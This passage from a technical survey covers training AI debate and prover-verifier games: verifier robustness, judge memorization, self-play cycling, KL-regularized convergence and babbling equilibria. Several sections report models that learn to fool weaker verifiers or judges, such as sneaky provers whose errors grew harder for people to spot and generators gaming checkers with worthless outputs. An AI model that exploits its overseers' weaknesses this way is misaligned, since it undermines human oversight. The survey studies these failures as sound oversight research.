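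Since both players start afresh each round, only the verifier's training data differs between rounds. The time a new sneaky prover takes to fool the verifier is therefore a fair measure of the verifier's robustness, and this time grew from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues also attacked the verifiers with separately trained sneaky provers. After the initial round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier that had used a hundredth of the prover's pretraining computation. Two of the three attacks kept working until round 4 against a verifier a tenth of that size.

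A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation was too weak, and training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, although poorly chosen training settings could also be the cause. This could also be a problem for debate, since the debater and judge in Anthropic's run were both Claude 2 models and differed mainly in that only the debater could read the passage.

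Over the rounds of training, contractors with 45 seconds per solution became better at judging the helpful prover's work. In a pilot study with possible design flaws, they became worse at judging the sneaky prover's work, because training against an improving verifier had made its errors harder for people to notice too.

One variant comes closer to debate because it removes the roles and rewards the prover only for convincing the verifier. In each round, the prover's accuracy eventually collapsed as it learned to exploit the verifier's errors. Kirchner and colleagues stopped each round when accuracy fell below 20%, then added solutions from throughout the round to the verifier's training data. Accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds, so the verifier was learning to resist manipulation even though the provers' rewards used no labels. However, they found no evidence that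 the solutions became easier for people to check.

### Learning only from correct verdicts

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, applied alternating rounds to a debate over whether a Python program solved a given problem. Each problem came with one correct program and one into which a model had inserted a subtle bug. Two GPT-4o provers argued for opposite verdicts. The verifier, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, questioned them and then accepted or rejected the program.

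All the players trained through eight rounds of expert iteration, a method in which a model learns to imitate its own successful attempts at a task. In each round, the players debated another tenth of the problems. The verifier then restarted from its original weights and trained on the transcripts from all rounds so far in which its verdict was right. The provers trained in the same way on transcripts in which they earned a positive reward.

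Training the verifier only on its correct verdicts preserves its bias. Suppose it judges 50 correct programs and 50 buggy ones, and accepts 10 of the correct ones and 5 of the buggy ones. Its 55 correct verdicts are 10 acceptances and 45 rejections, so it will train on more than four rejections for every acceptance, although half the programs were correct. The debate verifier accepted few programs at the start of training, and even fewer as training went on. Hammond and Adam-Day think the format contributed, because the prover arguing for rejection needs to find only one bug, while its opponent has to defend every line.

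To counter this, they used the labels more directly. For 80% of the transcripts at first, and a steadily shrinking share later, they kept the transcript whatever the verdict and replaced the verdict with the true answer. This brings the verifier's training close to the supervised learning in Anthropic's loop. It greatly reduced the drift towards rejection and raised the debate verifier's average accuracy. In every protocol they tested, it also reduced the share of programs that the verifier misjudged in all of ten attempts, and debate did particularly well.

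With ordinary expert iteration, debate and the other protocols were all modestly more accurate than a verifier trained alone. Two protocols in which the verifier questions provers who argue only for acceptance gained the most, about 11%. Substituting the true answers made the verifier trained alone much more accurate but changed the protocols' average accuracy only slightly, raising it for some and lowering it for others.

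Hammond and Adam-Day also trained provers and a verifier simultaneously, on a toy problem. Given two small networks of points and lines, the verifier had to decide whether they were the same network drawn differently. Each player was trained with its own PPO updates for 5,000 steps. In debate, the verifier's accuracy did not improve, whereas a verifier questioning a single prover learned to recognize almost all the matching pairs. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this difference to the task's simple solution, which is harder to learn with two provers. The verifier can pick a point in one network and ask the prover to find its counterpart in the other. The simultaneous and alternating runs used different tasks and different kinds of model, so comparing them doesn't show which schedule is better.

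### Joint training since 2025

Most later work on joint training pairs a model that solves problems with one that checks the solutions, without a debate between them. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) builds directly on the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, whose helpful prover reached about 60% accuracy on the grade-school problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. To avoid this loss, Kim and Lee separated solving the problem from making the solution easy to check. They first trained a solver to get the right answers, then froze it. They trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work so that a smaller verifier could check it, without changing the answer. A sneaky version of the translator argued for wrong answers.

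In each round, Kim and Lee reset the verifier to its original weights and trained it on solutions by the translators of every round so far. They gave each round twice the share of the one before, so after rounds 0, 1 and 2, the newest translators would account for 57% of the mixture and the oldest for 14%. Kirchner and colleagues had weighted earlier rounds equally. Doubling the shares focuses training on the opponents the verifier will face next, without dropping the older ones. Kim and Lee stored the old solutions, so they only had to generate new ones each round.

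The translators were 56.9% accurate, almost matching the solver's 57.0%. A prover trained in a similar way to the original method reached 22.3%, though Kim and Lee caution that this could be partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which also suggests that the verifier had become more robust. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. For debate, the experiment suggests that developers should train a model to find answers separately from training it to defend them, so that pressure to persuade a weak judge can't make the answers worse.

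Other recent methods don't reset the checker. *RL Tango* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a generator for a fixed number of steps, then a verifier for another fixed number, and repeats the cycle. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), a single model does both jobs. After every few steps of training on problems, it trains on judging the answers it just produced.

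*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to update a reasoning model and its checker, called a discriminator, at the same time. Before this joint training, a short stage of supervised learning adapts the discriminator to the required format. The discriminator explains its ratings, and limiting it to 128 tokens each time made training much faster without hurting the results. A similar limit could speed up training for a debate judge that has to reason in writing before every verdict.

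The most direct evidence for updating the verifier comes from *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), which compared training a generator and its verifier together with training the generator while the verifier stayed frozen. As the generator improved, the frozen verifier made more and more errors, while the jointly trained verifier's error rate dropped significantly. The generator also did better with joint training on all five test sets. However, these verifiers had no opponent to point out the generator's errors, so a frozen debate judge might not decline as quickly.

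In a common design for training a verifier with reinforcement learning, the verifier marks each step of a solution as right or wrong but is rewarded only if its final verdict matches the known answer. According to *STRIDE* (2026), the step marks are hard to reconcile with the final result, and a generator that learns from them receives unreliable updates. A judge that scored each speech in a debate but was rewarded only for a correct final verdict would face the same difficulty.

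*V₁* (2026) describes another failure, in a system that trains code generation and verification together. If the verifier trains on pairs of solutions that are both wrong, the generator may start to produce empty or obviously wrong programs. The verifier earns a high reward for spotting them, so its results look excellent even though the solutions are worthless. A debate with assigned sides avoids such pairs because one of the two answers is always correct. In a proposer–critic debate, the judge's accuracy could rise because the proposer's answers had become worse, so experimenters need to track the quality of those answers as well as the judge's accuracy.

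### Separate questions for the judge

A judge that trains on the debaters' questions may memorize the answers. Anthropic's blind judge did, and the judge that read the debates could have too, since it trained on the same labels. Once a judge has memorized that B is the answer, its verdict depends less on what the debaters write. Two different arguments for B then earn nearly the same reward, so the debater learns little from the difference. Comparing the judge's accuracy on training and validation questions would reveal this problem. Validation questions alone don't, because the judge hasn't memorized their answers.

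Kirchner and colleagues avoided the problem by training the verifier on one half of the questions and the provers on the other, and Kim and Lee did the same. But each player then gets only half of the labelled questions, which could be a serious loss for a set as small as Anthropic's 1,586.

*Beyond Risk Cues* (2026) offers a way to use every question. It describes a debate system for detecting scam videos, in which the judge trains after the debaters rather than alongside them. The method, called cross-fitting, splits the training videos into two halves and trains a separate debater on each. Each debater then argues about the half it has not seen. The judge can therefore train on debates about every video, and these debates resemble the ones it will get in use, when the videos are also new to the debater. The judge also trains on debates written by a teacher model and, for a quarter of the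 videos, on examples with no debate, so that it can still reach a verdict without one.

Cross-fitting trains the judge on debates about questions the debaters haven't practiced on, but the judge still trains on every label. In joint training, it would also require two debaters throughout the run, each generating debates for the judge on the other's practice questions. To keep memorized verdicts out of the rewards, each debater would also need its own judge, trained only on questions that debater doesn't practice on.

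## Why debaters in self-play cycle instead of settling

Debaters can fail to settle even when the judge never changes, because each debater's best tactic depends on what its opponent is doing, and the opponent is learning too. In some games, this makes the players cycle through the same tactics. The mathematics below assumes a frozen judge, and the experiments all used frozen judges, fixed preference models or the rules of a game.

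### Two objections and one reply

Suppose Alice argues for Alaska and Bob for Bali, and each writes a single statement without seeing the other's, as in Anthropic's 2023 run. Alice has room for one objection to Bali, either that the passport won't arrive in time or that the flights cost too much. Bob has room to answer one objection in advance. The judge sides with Bob if he has answered the objection Alice raises, and otherwise with Alice.

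Let *x* describe Alice's habit, from 1 (she always raises the passport) to −1 (she always raises the cost). Let *y* describe Bob's, from 1 (he always prepares for the cost) to −1 (he always prepares for the passport). Alice's chance of winning is then

(1 + xy) / 2

Alice gains when *xy* rises, and Bob gains when it falls. The only equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0, where both choose at random with equal odds. If Alice favored either objection, Bob could prepare for it, and if Bob favored either reply, Alice could raise the other objection.

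Now let both learn by gradient steps of size 0.1. The gradient of *xy* is *y* for Alice and *x* for Bob, so each step is

x ← x + 0.1y

y ← y − 0.1x

Suppose that Alice starts out raising the passport 75% of the time (*x* = 0.5) and Bob has no preference (*y* = 0).

| Step | Alice raises the passport | Bob prepares for the passport |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 50% |
| 16 | 49% | 77% |
| 32 | 21% | 49% |
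| 47 | 49% | 18% |
| 63 | 84% | 50% |

Bob learns to mention expedited service, so Alice switches to the cost. Bob then learns to mention cheap flights, and Alice goes back to the passport. After 63 steps they have completed a lap, but Alice's preference is stronger than when she started. Squaring the two updates and adding them shows why:

(x + 0.1y)² + (y − 0.1x)² = 1.01(x² + y²)

The distance from equilibrium grows by about half a percent at each step (a factor of √1.01), so after 100 steps it is 1.64 times its starting value. It grows because each step follows a straight line tangent to a circle around the equilibrium and ends slightly outside that circle.

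Smaller steps reduce this drift. With steps a quarter of the size, the debaters need 400 steps to travel as far around the circle, and their distance from equilibrium grows by only 13%. The lower learning rate that Kenton and colleagues used would slow the drift in this example, but the debaters would still circle. If Alice and Bob take turns, so that Bob responds to Alice's updated habit, the drift disappears, but they keep circling.

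Debaters can cycle through any set of tactics that beat one another in a circle. If critics pick at details, a proposer may learn to write brief answers. Critics then learn to complain about skipped steps, so longer answers start winning again. Each change looks like progress because it wins more verdicts at the time, but after a full cycle the debaters argue no better than before.

If Bob could read Alice's statement before making his own, he would answer the objection she had raised and would not have to guess it. When players take turns and see every earlier move, a finite game always has an equilibrium in which nobody needs to choose at random. This may be one reason why Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling, since their critic read the solution before replying.

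### The average settles, but the latest model may not

The circling doesn't depend on the details of the example. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a large family of learning rules called "follow the regularized leader". Each player keeps a running total of what every tactic would have earned so far and uses the tactics with the highest totals most often. A regularizer, a penalty on committing too strongly to one tactic, keeps these choices smooth.

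"Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning" proves that if a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every tactic, almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The result holds for any of the usual regularizers, even if the two players use different ones.

The proof tracks the differences between the tactics' running totals. A set of possible starting points keeps the same volume as it moves, so it can't shrink to a single point. A certain measure of distance from the equilibrium also stays constant, so the differences can't grow without limit. Poincaré proved in 1890 that such a system keeps returning close to where it started, for almost every starting point.

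Tactics that no equilibrium uses die out, and the players circle among the rest. They can settle only if the game has exactly one equilibrium and neither player chooses at random in it, which Mertikopoulos and colleagues call a fairly restrictive requirement. Their players circle without drifting outward because the proof treats learning as continuous.

By another measure, the same players that Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied learn very well. A player's *regret* is how much more it could have earned by using the best single tactic throughout. These players' average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the time they have spent playing. When both players' average regret goes to zero in a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach an equilibrium.

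Researchers call this *average-iterate convergence*. *Last-iterate convergence* is stronger, because it requires the latest strategies to approach the equilibrium too. After 100 steps of the vacation example, Alice raises the cost 85% of the time and Bob prepares for it 71% of the time. Averaged over all 100 steps, the figures are 52% and 44%. The averaged strategies are 0.13 from the equilibrium, and the latest ones are 0.82 away.

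Cycling matters because developers usually keep only the final model. An opponent who always prepared for the cost argument would beat the final Alice 85% of the time. If training had stopped 30 steps earlier, she would have favored the passport argument instead. Only the arguments cycle in this example, because Alice always defends Alaska. If debaters choose their own answers, the answers could cycle too, and a user who takes the opening answer would get whichever answer the debater favored when training stopped.

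Averaging the weights of saved models does not average their behavior, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. To get the average behavior, a developer would have to store many versions of the model and pick one at random for each debate. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, consider this too resource-intensive for large language models.

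### When there are too many arguments to list

A player who can raise only two objections can easily keep a total for each. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, asked how debaters could keep their regret low when there are too many possible arguments to list. In their model, each debater chooses among *N* arguments, where *N* is 2 to the power of the response's length, which can be in the hundreds or thousands.

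They assume that each debater has an *oracle*, a procedure that finds the best argument against everything the opponent has said so far. A language model would play this part in practice. Earlier work had shown that an exact oracle is not enough, because an efficient method that relies on it can still have regret on the order of √*N*. A *smooth* oracle adds random noise to each argument's total before picking the highest. With a smooth oracle, regret over *T* rounds is at most on the order of

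√(T ln N)

If *N* is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the average regret per round falls to 0.1 after about 69,000 rounds, ignoring the constant in front of the formula. That is a lot of rounds on one question, but a method whose regret grew with √*N* would need far too many rounds to be practical.

Chen and colleagues then added noise to actual debates. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 of the easier QuALITY questions, and only the debaters could read the passage. Each debate lasted up to five rounds, and the judge stated a probability for each answer after every round. In the noisy version, the debaters sampled their words at random instead of always choosing the most likely one, and saw slightly altered versions of the judge's probabilities. The judge picked the right answer more often in the noisy debates than in those without noise (p = 0.045, one-tailed test).

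This only weakly supports the theory. Chen and colleagues tried three kinds of noise, and only the combination of random sampling and altered probabilities produced a statistically significant gain. They also didn't train any weights, so the experiment couldn't show whether learning debaters would cycle. The gain may simply mean that GPT-3.5 debates better when its wording varies.

In *The Hidden Game Problem*, Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025) observe that most possible arguments are useless. They suppose that a small hidden set of *r* arguments earns more than anything outside it, whatever the opponent does. Their method starts with a short list of arguments and, in the early rounds, adds best replies to what the opponent has done. Since every best reply belongs to the hidden set, the list stays short, and the player only has to learn which arguments on it to use.

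The method limits *swap regret*, which is what a player could have gained by replacing each argument, wherever it used it, with some other argument. In a game that isn't zero-sum, low swap regret leads average play to a *correlated equilibrium*, a joint pattern of play that neither side gains by departing from. This could be useful in debates with length penalties, which are not zero-sum. The bound is on the order of

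√(T r³ log r)

It doesn't depend on *N*, but it grows quickly with *r*. Again ignoring constants, reaching an average swap regret of 0.1 takes about 230,000 rounds with 10 good arguments and 460 million with 100.

Buzaglo and colleagues give grammatical, relevant sentences as an example of a hidden set. Trained language models write almost nothing but such sentences, so the hard part is choosing among reasonable arguments. The passport and cost objections would both be in the hidden set, where the payoffs can take any form, including one that makes the players cycle.

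*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak et al., 2026) points out that both analyses assume a fixed table of payoffs and show only that play converges when averaged over time. Both also assume that the equilibrium answer is correct. The debaters never have to learn what convinces the judge, because the oracle already has that information.

In Lechner and colleagues' model, the judge follows a fixed rule that the debaters have to discover, and they get one verdict per question. In one example, the debaters settle too early. The proposer picks one of two answers and one of two arguments. The judge rules correctly whatever the critic says if the proposer uses the first argument, but accepts the critic's claim if it uses the second. The proposer changes its choice only after losing.

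Stable play does not prove that the answer is right. If the proposer begins with the wrong answer and the second argument, and the critic agrees, the judge accepts the answer. The proposer then has no reason to change, so it stays wrong forever. If the first choices are random, the chance of this start is one in four. A critic that always contradicts the proposer prevents it, and the expected number of mistakes is then at most 1.5. In another example, opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds even though both keep their worst-case regret as low as possible, while debaters that cooperate make at most one mistake.

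### A pull toward a reference model

A steady pull toward a fixed point can stop the circling. Suppose that, in the vacation example, each debater also pays a cost for moving away from (0, 0), and that the pull has strength 0.1:

x ← x + 0.1(y − 0.1x)

y ← y − 0.1(x + 0.1y)

Each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. After 100 steps, the distance falls to about 0.61 of its starting value, instead of growing to 1.64 times that value. With the same pull, steps larger than about 0.2 would still make the debaters spiral outward.

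The players that Mertikopoulos and colleagues study cycle even though they use a regularizer, because the regularizer only smooths their response to the running totals of payoffs and does not pull them back toward one point at every step.

Since nobody knows the equilibrium in advance, developers usually pull the debaters toward the model as it was before training. Suppose this reference model always raises the passport as Alice and has no preference as Bob, so the reference is (1, 0). The debaters then settle at about (0.01, −0.10). Alice chooses almost evenly, but Bob prepares for the passport 55% of the time, so an opponent who always raised the cost would beat him 55% of the time.

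This drawback of stabilizing the debaters grows with the strength of the pull. A pull ten times as strong makes the debaters settle much faster, but they settle at (0.5, −0.5), where Alice raises the passport 75% of the time and Bob prepares for it just as often.

For language models, the pull is usually a KL penalty. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method of this kind called *magnetic mirror descent*. At each step, the player chooses the new strategy π that maximizes

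payoff − α·KL(π ‖ magnet) − (1/η)·KL(π ‖ previous strategy)

The magnet is the reference, and α is the strength of its pull. The last term limits how far the strategy can move in one step, and η is the step size.

The latest strategies are guaranteed to converge if η is no larger than α/*L*², where *L* measures how sharply the gradients change as the strategies change. Each step then divides a measure of the distance to the resting point by 1 + ηα. In the vacation example, *L* is 1, so the guarantee allows η up to 0.1. The measure can be the squared distance, and with η at 0.1 the distance again falls to 0.61 after 100 steps.

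If the magnet is a uniform random choice, the resting point is a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which players choose better options more often but sometimes choose worse ones. Sokota and colleagues reported good results from self-play on small board games with hidden information, such as a version of tic-tac-toe.

Moving the magnet can remove the bias. Wang and colleagues let the players approach a resting point, then make that point the new magnet and repeat the process. In the vacation example, the first resting point is about 0.1 from the equilibrium and the second about 0.01. Each move shrinks the bias tenfold, but the debaters need around 460 steps to get ten times closer to each new resting point.

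Wang and colleagues prove that this process leads to the equilibrium of the original game. However, *NashDreamer* (2026), which uses magnetic mirror descent in games with hidden information, reports that no convergence results are known for a moving magnet. The two claims may be compatible, since each player in Wang and colleagues' game writes only one response. Even so, their proof is not a safe basis for expecting a multi-turn debate to converge.

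*Regularized Nash dynamics* applies the pull toward the reference policy through the reward instead of the update. A player loses reward for choosing an action more often than the reference would, and gains reward when its opponent does the same, so the game remains zero-sum. Each time play settles, the reference can move to the new resting point, as the magnet does.

### What researchers have tried on language models

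Wang and colleagues tested the moving magnet on language models, though not in debates. In their preference game, a model writes a response to a prompt, an earlier version of it writes another, and a fixed preference model chooses between them. Every so often, the current model replaces both the opponent and the magnet, so they need to store only one extra model.

They trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, to give safer answers. On one set of prompts, the harm score a separate model gave its answers fell from 6.37 before training to −11.38 after three rounds of self-play. Training on the same number of prompts without self-play lowered the score only to −4.18. Keeping the reference fixed also gave worse results than updating it. With the larger Llama-3-8B, the average score on a set of general tests rose only from 33.2 to 34.0 over four rounds.

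These results show that self-play with a moving reference can work well on language models, but not that it stopped a cycle, because Wang and colleagues measured convergence only in a small poker game. The fixed reference may have done worse only because it kept the model from learning as much. Wang and colleagues also tested a variant that puts the pull toward the reference in the reward, as regularized Nash dynamics does.

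*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) uses the simpler fixed reference. One model plays both a challenger, which writes tasks, and a solver, which answers them, and KL terms penalize both roles for moving away from the starting model.

*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) has each player anticipate the opponent instead. In the simplest form, each player doubles the latest gradient and subtracts the previous one. That alone reduces the distance in the vacation example to about 0.61 after 100 steps, without moving the resting point. The method has a better theoretical bound than ordinary mirror descent on how much the players could still gain by changing strategy. However, its objective has no KL terms, and without them the latest model may not converge.

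### Training against past opponents

Another approach is to save earlier versions of each debater and draw training opponents from them. A debater that has forgotten how to answer an old tactic would then face it again. The idea is related to *fictitious play*, in which each player finds its best reply to the opponent's average strategy so far. In a zero-sum game, the players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium, although their latest strategies can keep changing.

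Training against a pool of past opponents can make circling worse when debaters learn by gradient steps. If Alice and Bob each train against the average of all of the other's past habits, each responds partly to habits the other has already dropped. In the vacation example, this delay makes the distance from equilibrium grow about 14-fold over 100 steps, for example from 0.05 to 0.7.

How much a pool helps therefore depends on whether a debater can combine tactics. If Bob has room to answer both objections, he can learn to do so by practicing against old versions of Alice, and she then gains nothing by switching. If he has room for only one answer, more practice can't give him a reply that works against both. Very tight word limits could create this problem in real debates.

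There is little evidence on whether training against a pool of earlier versions helps, and it comes mostly from outside debate. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), agents that were not language models learned a card game by playing either their current selves or saved earlier versions. Those trained against the pool did slightly worse, winning 40.6% of games against the strongest scripted opponent, compared with 43.5% for those trained against their current selves. They spent part of their training on opponents' mistakes that they could already exploit. A longer run might have favored the pool, and win rates against scripted opponents don't measure cycling.

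Training against only the most recent version takes fewer resources than keeping a pool of opponents. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) describes language models that learned a repeated game between a seeker and a hider by playing against a frozen copy of the previous version. In a separate run, the model trained for 300 steps against a frozen copy of its starting point, and its results at six checkpoints did not improve steadily.

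The final model from that run won about 27 points per match against a simple scripted strategy but lost 10 to 12 against GPT-5.4, whether it played seeker or hider. In a zero-sum game, a player at equilibrium would at least break even across the two roles, so this model had probably not reached equilibrium. But each result comes from only 20 matches, and uneven progress can have causes other than cycling.

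*Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) pools training data instead of opponents. After each round of self-play, every role retrains from the initial model on successful episodes from all rounds. Kirchner and colleagues pooled their verifier's training data similarly. None of the debate runs described so far drew the debaters' opponents from a pool of past debaters.

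Freezing one debater would rule out cycling, since the other would train against a fixed opponent. But when Kenton and colleagues used existing models as frozen critics in preliminary runs, debate did no better than training without a critic. They concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their runs without self-play, where they think the model overfitted to its opponent.

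### How far the theory reaches

The theory describes players who adjust the probability of each tactic directly, using exact gradients or an oracle. Training a language model instead adjusts billions of weights, which affect those probabilities in complicated ways. Averaging and damping work in the vacation example because its payoffs are linear in each player's probabilities, but a debate's payoffs are not linear in the weights. A method that converges in the example may therefore fail in a real run, even with a frozen judge.

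Debaters also estimate their gradients from a few debates and noisy verdicts, so even with a pull toward a reference, they would keep moving around the resting point. When one model plays both roles, an update that changes Alice's choice of objection may also change how Bob prepares, but the equations treat *x* and *y* as separate.

The theory also doesn't predict how long a full cycle would take for language models. It took 63 steps in the vacation example only because of the step size, and Anthropic's run lasted 50 steps. A run that covers only part of a cycle would look like steady improvement.

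## How a learning judge changes what the debaters converge to

Two debaters trained against each other can cycle around an equilibrium without reaching it, even when their judge never changes. If the judge also learns, the equilibrium itself moves, because the judge's verdicts set the debaters' payoffs. The evidence for this comes from theory and small simulations, none of which involved debates between language models.

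### Why the game is no longer zero-sum

When each debater's reward is its lead in the judge's logits, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. A learning judge has a score of its own, the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, and nothing cancels that score. Suppose answer B is correct:

| Judge's probability for A | Debater A | Debater B | Judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
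| 69% | +0.8 | −0.8 | −1.17 | −1.17 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 31% | −0.8 | +0.8 | −0.37 | −0.37 |

Here, debater B and the judge both gain at debater A's expense. If A were correct, the judge's interests would align with debater A's instead.

This removes the guarantee that low average regret leads to an equilibrium on average, which relied on a two-player zero-sum game.

A learning judge can also change the debaters' equilibrium. In the vacation debate with a frozen judge, an unanswered objection always won, and at equilibrium Alice and Bob each chose the passport half the time and the cost half the time. Suppose the judge learns that flight prices rarely decide which vacation is better, so that an unanswered cost objection now wins only half the time. At the new equilibrium, Bob prepares for the passport two thirds of the time, and Alice raises the cost two thirds of the time.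 She uses the weaker objection more often because Bob is guarding against the stronger one. Her chance of winning falls from one half to one third, although she argues as well as before.

Equilibrium drift occurs when updates to the judge change the strategies that the debaters converge to. Debaters that had fully converged under the old judge would have to adapt, and then adapt again after the judge's next update. The drift stops only when the judge has nothing more to learn from the debates it sees.

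Ground-truth labels give the judge a fixed standard while the rest of the system changes during training. *J-Zero* (2026) describes a system without debate or external labels, in which a judge learns alongside a challenger that writes tasks and a solver that answers them. Some of the judge's training pairs rank the solver's answer above the challenger's, because only the solver is trained to answer well. The ranking can't come from the judge's own scores, because the judge would then be learning from its own judgments. Debate doesn't provide such a ranking, since both debaters are trained to persuade.

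### A toy model of padding

The following model is purely illustrative, with no data behind it. Suppose debaters can pad their arguments with extra words, and the judge gives a bonus for length. Up to a certain resting level, the extra words contain evidence, so longer arguments are more often right and the judge learns to raise the bonus. Above that level they are filler that no longer predicts the truth, so the judge lowers it. Let *x* be the debaters' padding and *y* the judge's bonus, both measured from their resting levels. With both learning rates at 0.1, each step is

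x ← x + 0.1y

y ← y − 0.1x

These equations are the same as those for the two vacation debaters, with the judge in Bob's place. If the judge and the debaters update simultaneously, each responding to the other's old value, they again spiral outward. After 200 steps, they are about 2.7 times as far from the resting point as when they started. For example, if the resting level is 100 words of padding and the debaters start at 120, the padding peaks at 127 words after one lap, 137 after two and 151 after three.

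If the updates alternate, the judge responds to the debaters' new padding, not the old. The quantity *x*² + 0.1*xy* + *y*² then stays constant, so the distance stays within about 3% of its starting value. The padding returns to about 120 words in every cycle.

*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves both results for this game and also proves that the average of the alternating updates approaches the resting point. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) reports that simultaneous updates diverge at any constant learning rate, while alternating updates stay bounded up to a certain rate. In the padding model, that rate is 2. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) shows that the players' regret also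 stays bounded under alternating updates.

A training loop that updates both the debater and the judge on the same batch of debates is simultaneous in this sense. To alternate, the developer would update the debater, generate new debates and train the judge on those, which requires an extra batch each time.

### When one side learns much faster

In this model, making one side faster and the other slower doesn't help, because the growth depends only on the product of the two rates. But the model leaves out something important. Its judge keeps lowering the bonus for as long as padding is high, whereas a judge that trains on labels has a best bonus for each level of padding and moves toward it. If the best bonus is −*x*, the judge's update at a rate of 0.1 becomes

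y ← y − 0.1(x + y)

The debaters and judge can now settle even with simultaneous updates, and their relative speed matters:

| Debaters' rate | Judge's rate | Padding after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 100 words |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 words |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 87 words |
| 1 | 0.1 | Still swinging by about 20 words either way |

When the judge learns slowly, the debaters overshoot. They keep adding words long after padding has stopped predicting the truth, then cut too many while the judge's bonus for length recovers. A judge that learns slowly enough is effectively frozen.

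A fast judge looks safe in the table only because it is always given the best bonus. A real judge has to estimate that bonus from a limited number of labelled debates. If it trains hard on each new batch, it may memorize answers or fit the latest debaters' quirks, and the debaters' rewards will fluctuate as a result.

### The uninformative equilibrium

Joint training can also converge to a state where the debate is useless. Suppose the judge ignores the arguments and always answers 50–50. Every argument then earns the same reward, so none beats the baseline and the debaters get no gradient. Suppose also that the arguments are unrelated to the truth and each answer is right half the time. If the judge has no other information about the questions, it can't do better than answering 50–50, which gives a log loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. No player can gain by changing its strategy alone, so this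 is an equilibrium.

Training a judge and debaters together can lead to what game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, in which the debaters' arguments carry no information and the judge ignores them. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) identifies this with a familiar problem in reinforcement learning, where agents have a communication channel and ignore it. The paper also warns that a useful way of communicating won't survive training unless it is itself an equilibrium.

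The idea comes from the theory of *cheap talk*, which covers messages that nobody can verify and that don't directly affect the sender's payoff. In the standard model, by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, an adviser knows a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a listener, who then picks a number. The listener wants to pick the true number, but the adviser wants the listener to pick a slightly higher one, say by 0.1. If the listener believed exact reports, the adviser would exaggerate and the listener would learn to discount them, so exact reporting can't last.

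Vaguer messages can persist in equilibrium. With a bias of 0.1, for example, the adviser can say only whether the number is below or above 0.3. By the formula in *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), the listener's average squared error is then 0.031, compared with 0.083 if the adviser babbles. But babbling is always an equilibrium too, so training won't necessarily find the better one.

Debaters with assigned sides have less in common with the judge than this adviser has with its listener, since each is rewarded when its own answer wins, whatever the truth is. If their arguments were pure cheap talk, babbling would be the only equilibrium. Under any fixed judge's rule, the debaters could say the same things for the same rewards whether A or B was correct. They would be playing the same zero-sum game in both cases, so debater A's average reward at equilibrium would also be the same. If the reward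 is the judge's probability, the judge must therefore assign A's answer the same average probability whether it is right or wrong. But a calibrated judge whose probabilities varied between debates would assign A's answer a higher average probability when it was right. A calibrated judge must therefore give the same probability in every debate, which means it learns nothing from the arguments.

Debate can work only if the truth affects what debaters can say or how persuasive their arguments are. Verified quotations meet this condition because a debater can't quote a passage that doesn't exist, and so does a judge that can check some claims for itself. The 2018 claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie means that true and false answers are not equally easy to defend.

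### Can training escape from babbling?

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies how a learning adviser behaves in the cheap-talk model. The adviser uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps an estimate of the reward from each message in each situation. The listener always gives the best response to the adviser's current strategy, like a judge that learns almost instantly.

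When the adviser and listener want the same thing, babbling does not last. If the adviser happens to send one message slightly more often when the number is high, the listener will respond to that message with a slightly higher number. Sending the message when the number is high then earns more reward, so the adviser does it more often, and the message's meaning becomes clearer. In 1,000 simulations that began with babbling, the adviser ended up providing between 98.0% and 99.5% of the possible benefit. It never provided 100%, partly because it kept trying random messages and the listener allowed for that.

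Calvano and colleagues prove that no stable outcome exists when the adviser wants a higher number than the listener does. In their simulations, the adviser sends one message for all the highest numbers. For lower numbers, it keeps switching to the message used for the next number up, and the listener keeps revising its interpretation of the messages. This resembles the padding cycle, but the messages stay informative throughout. Both players do better than in the best equilibrium of the original model, so a debate that cycles may still be useful to its judge.

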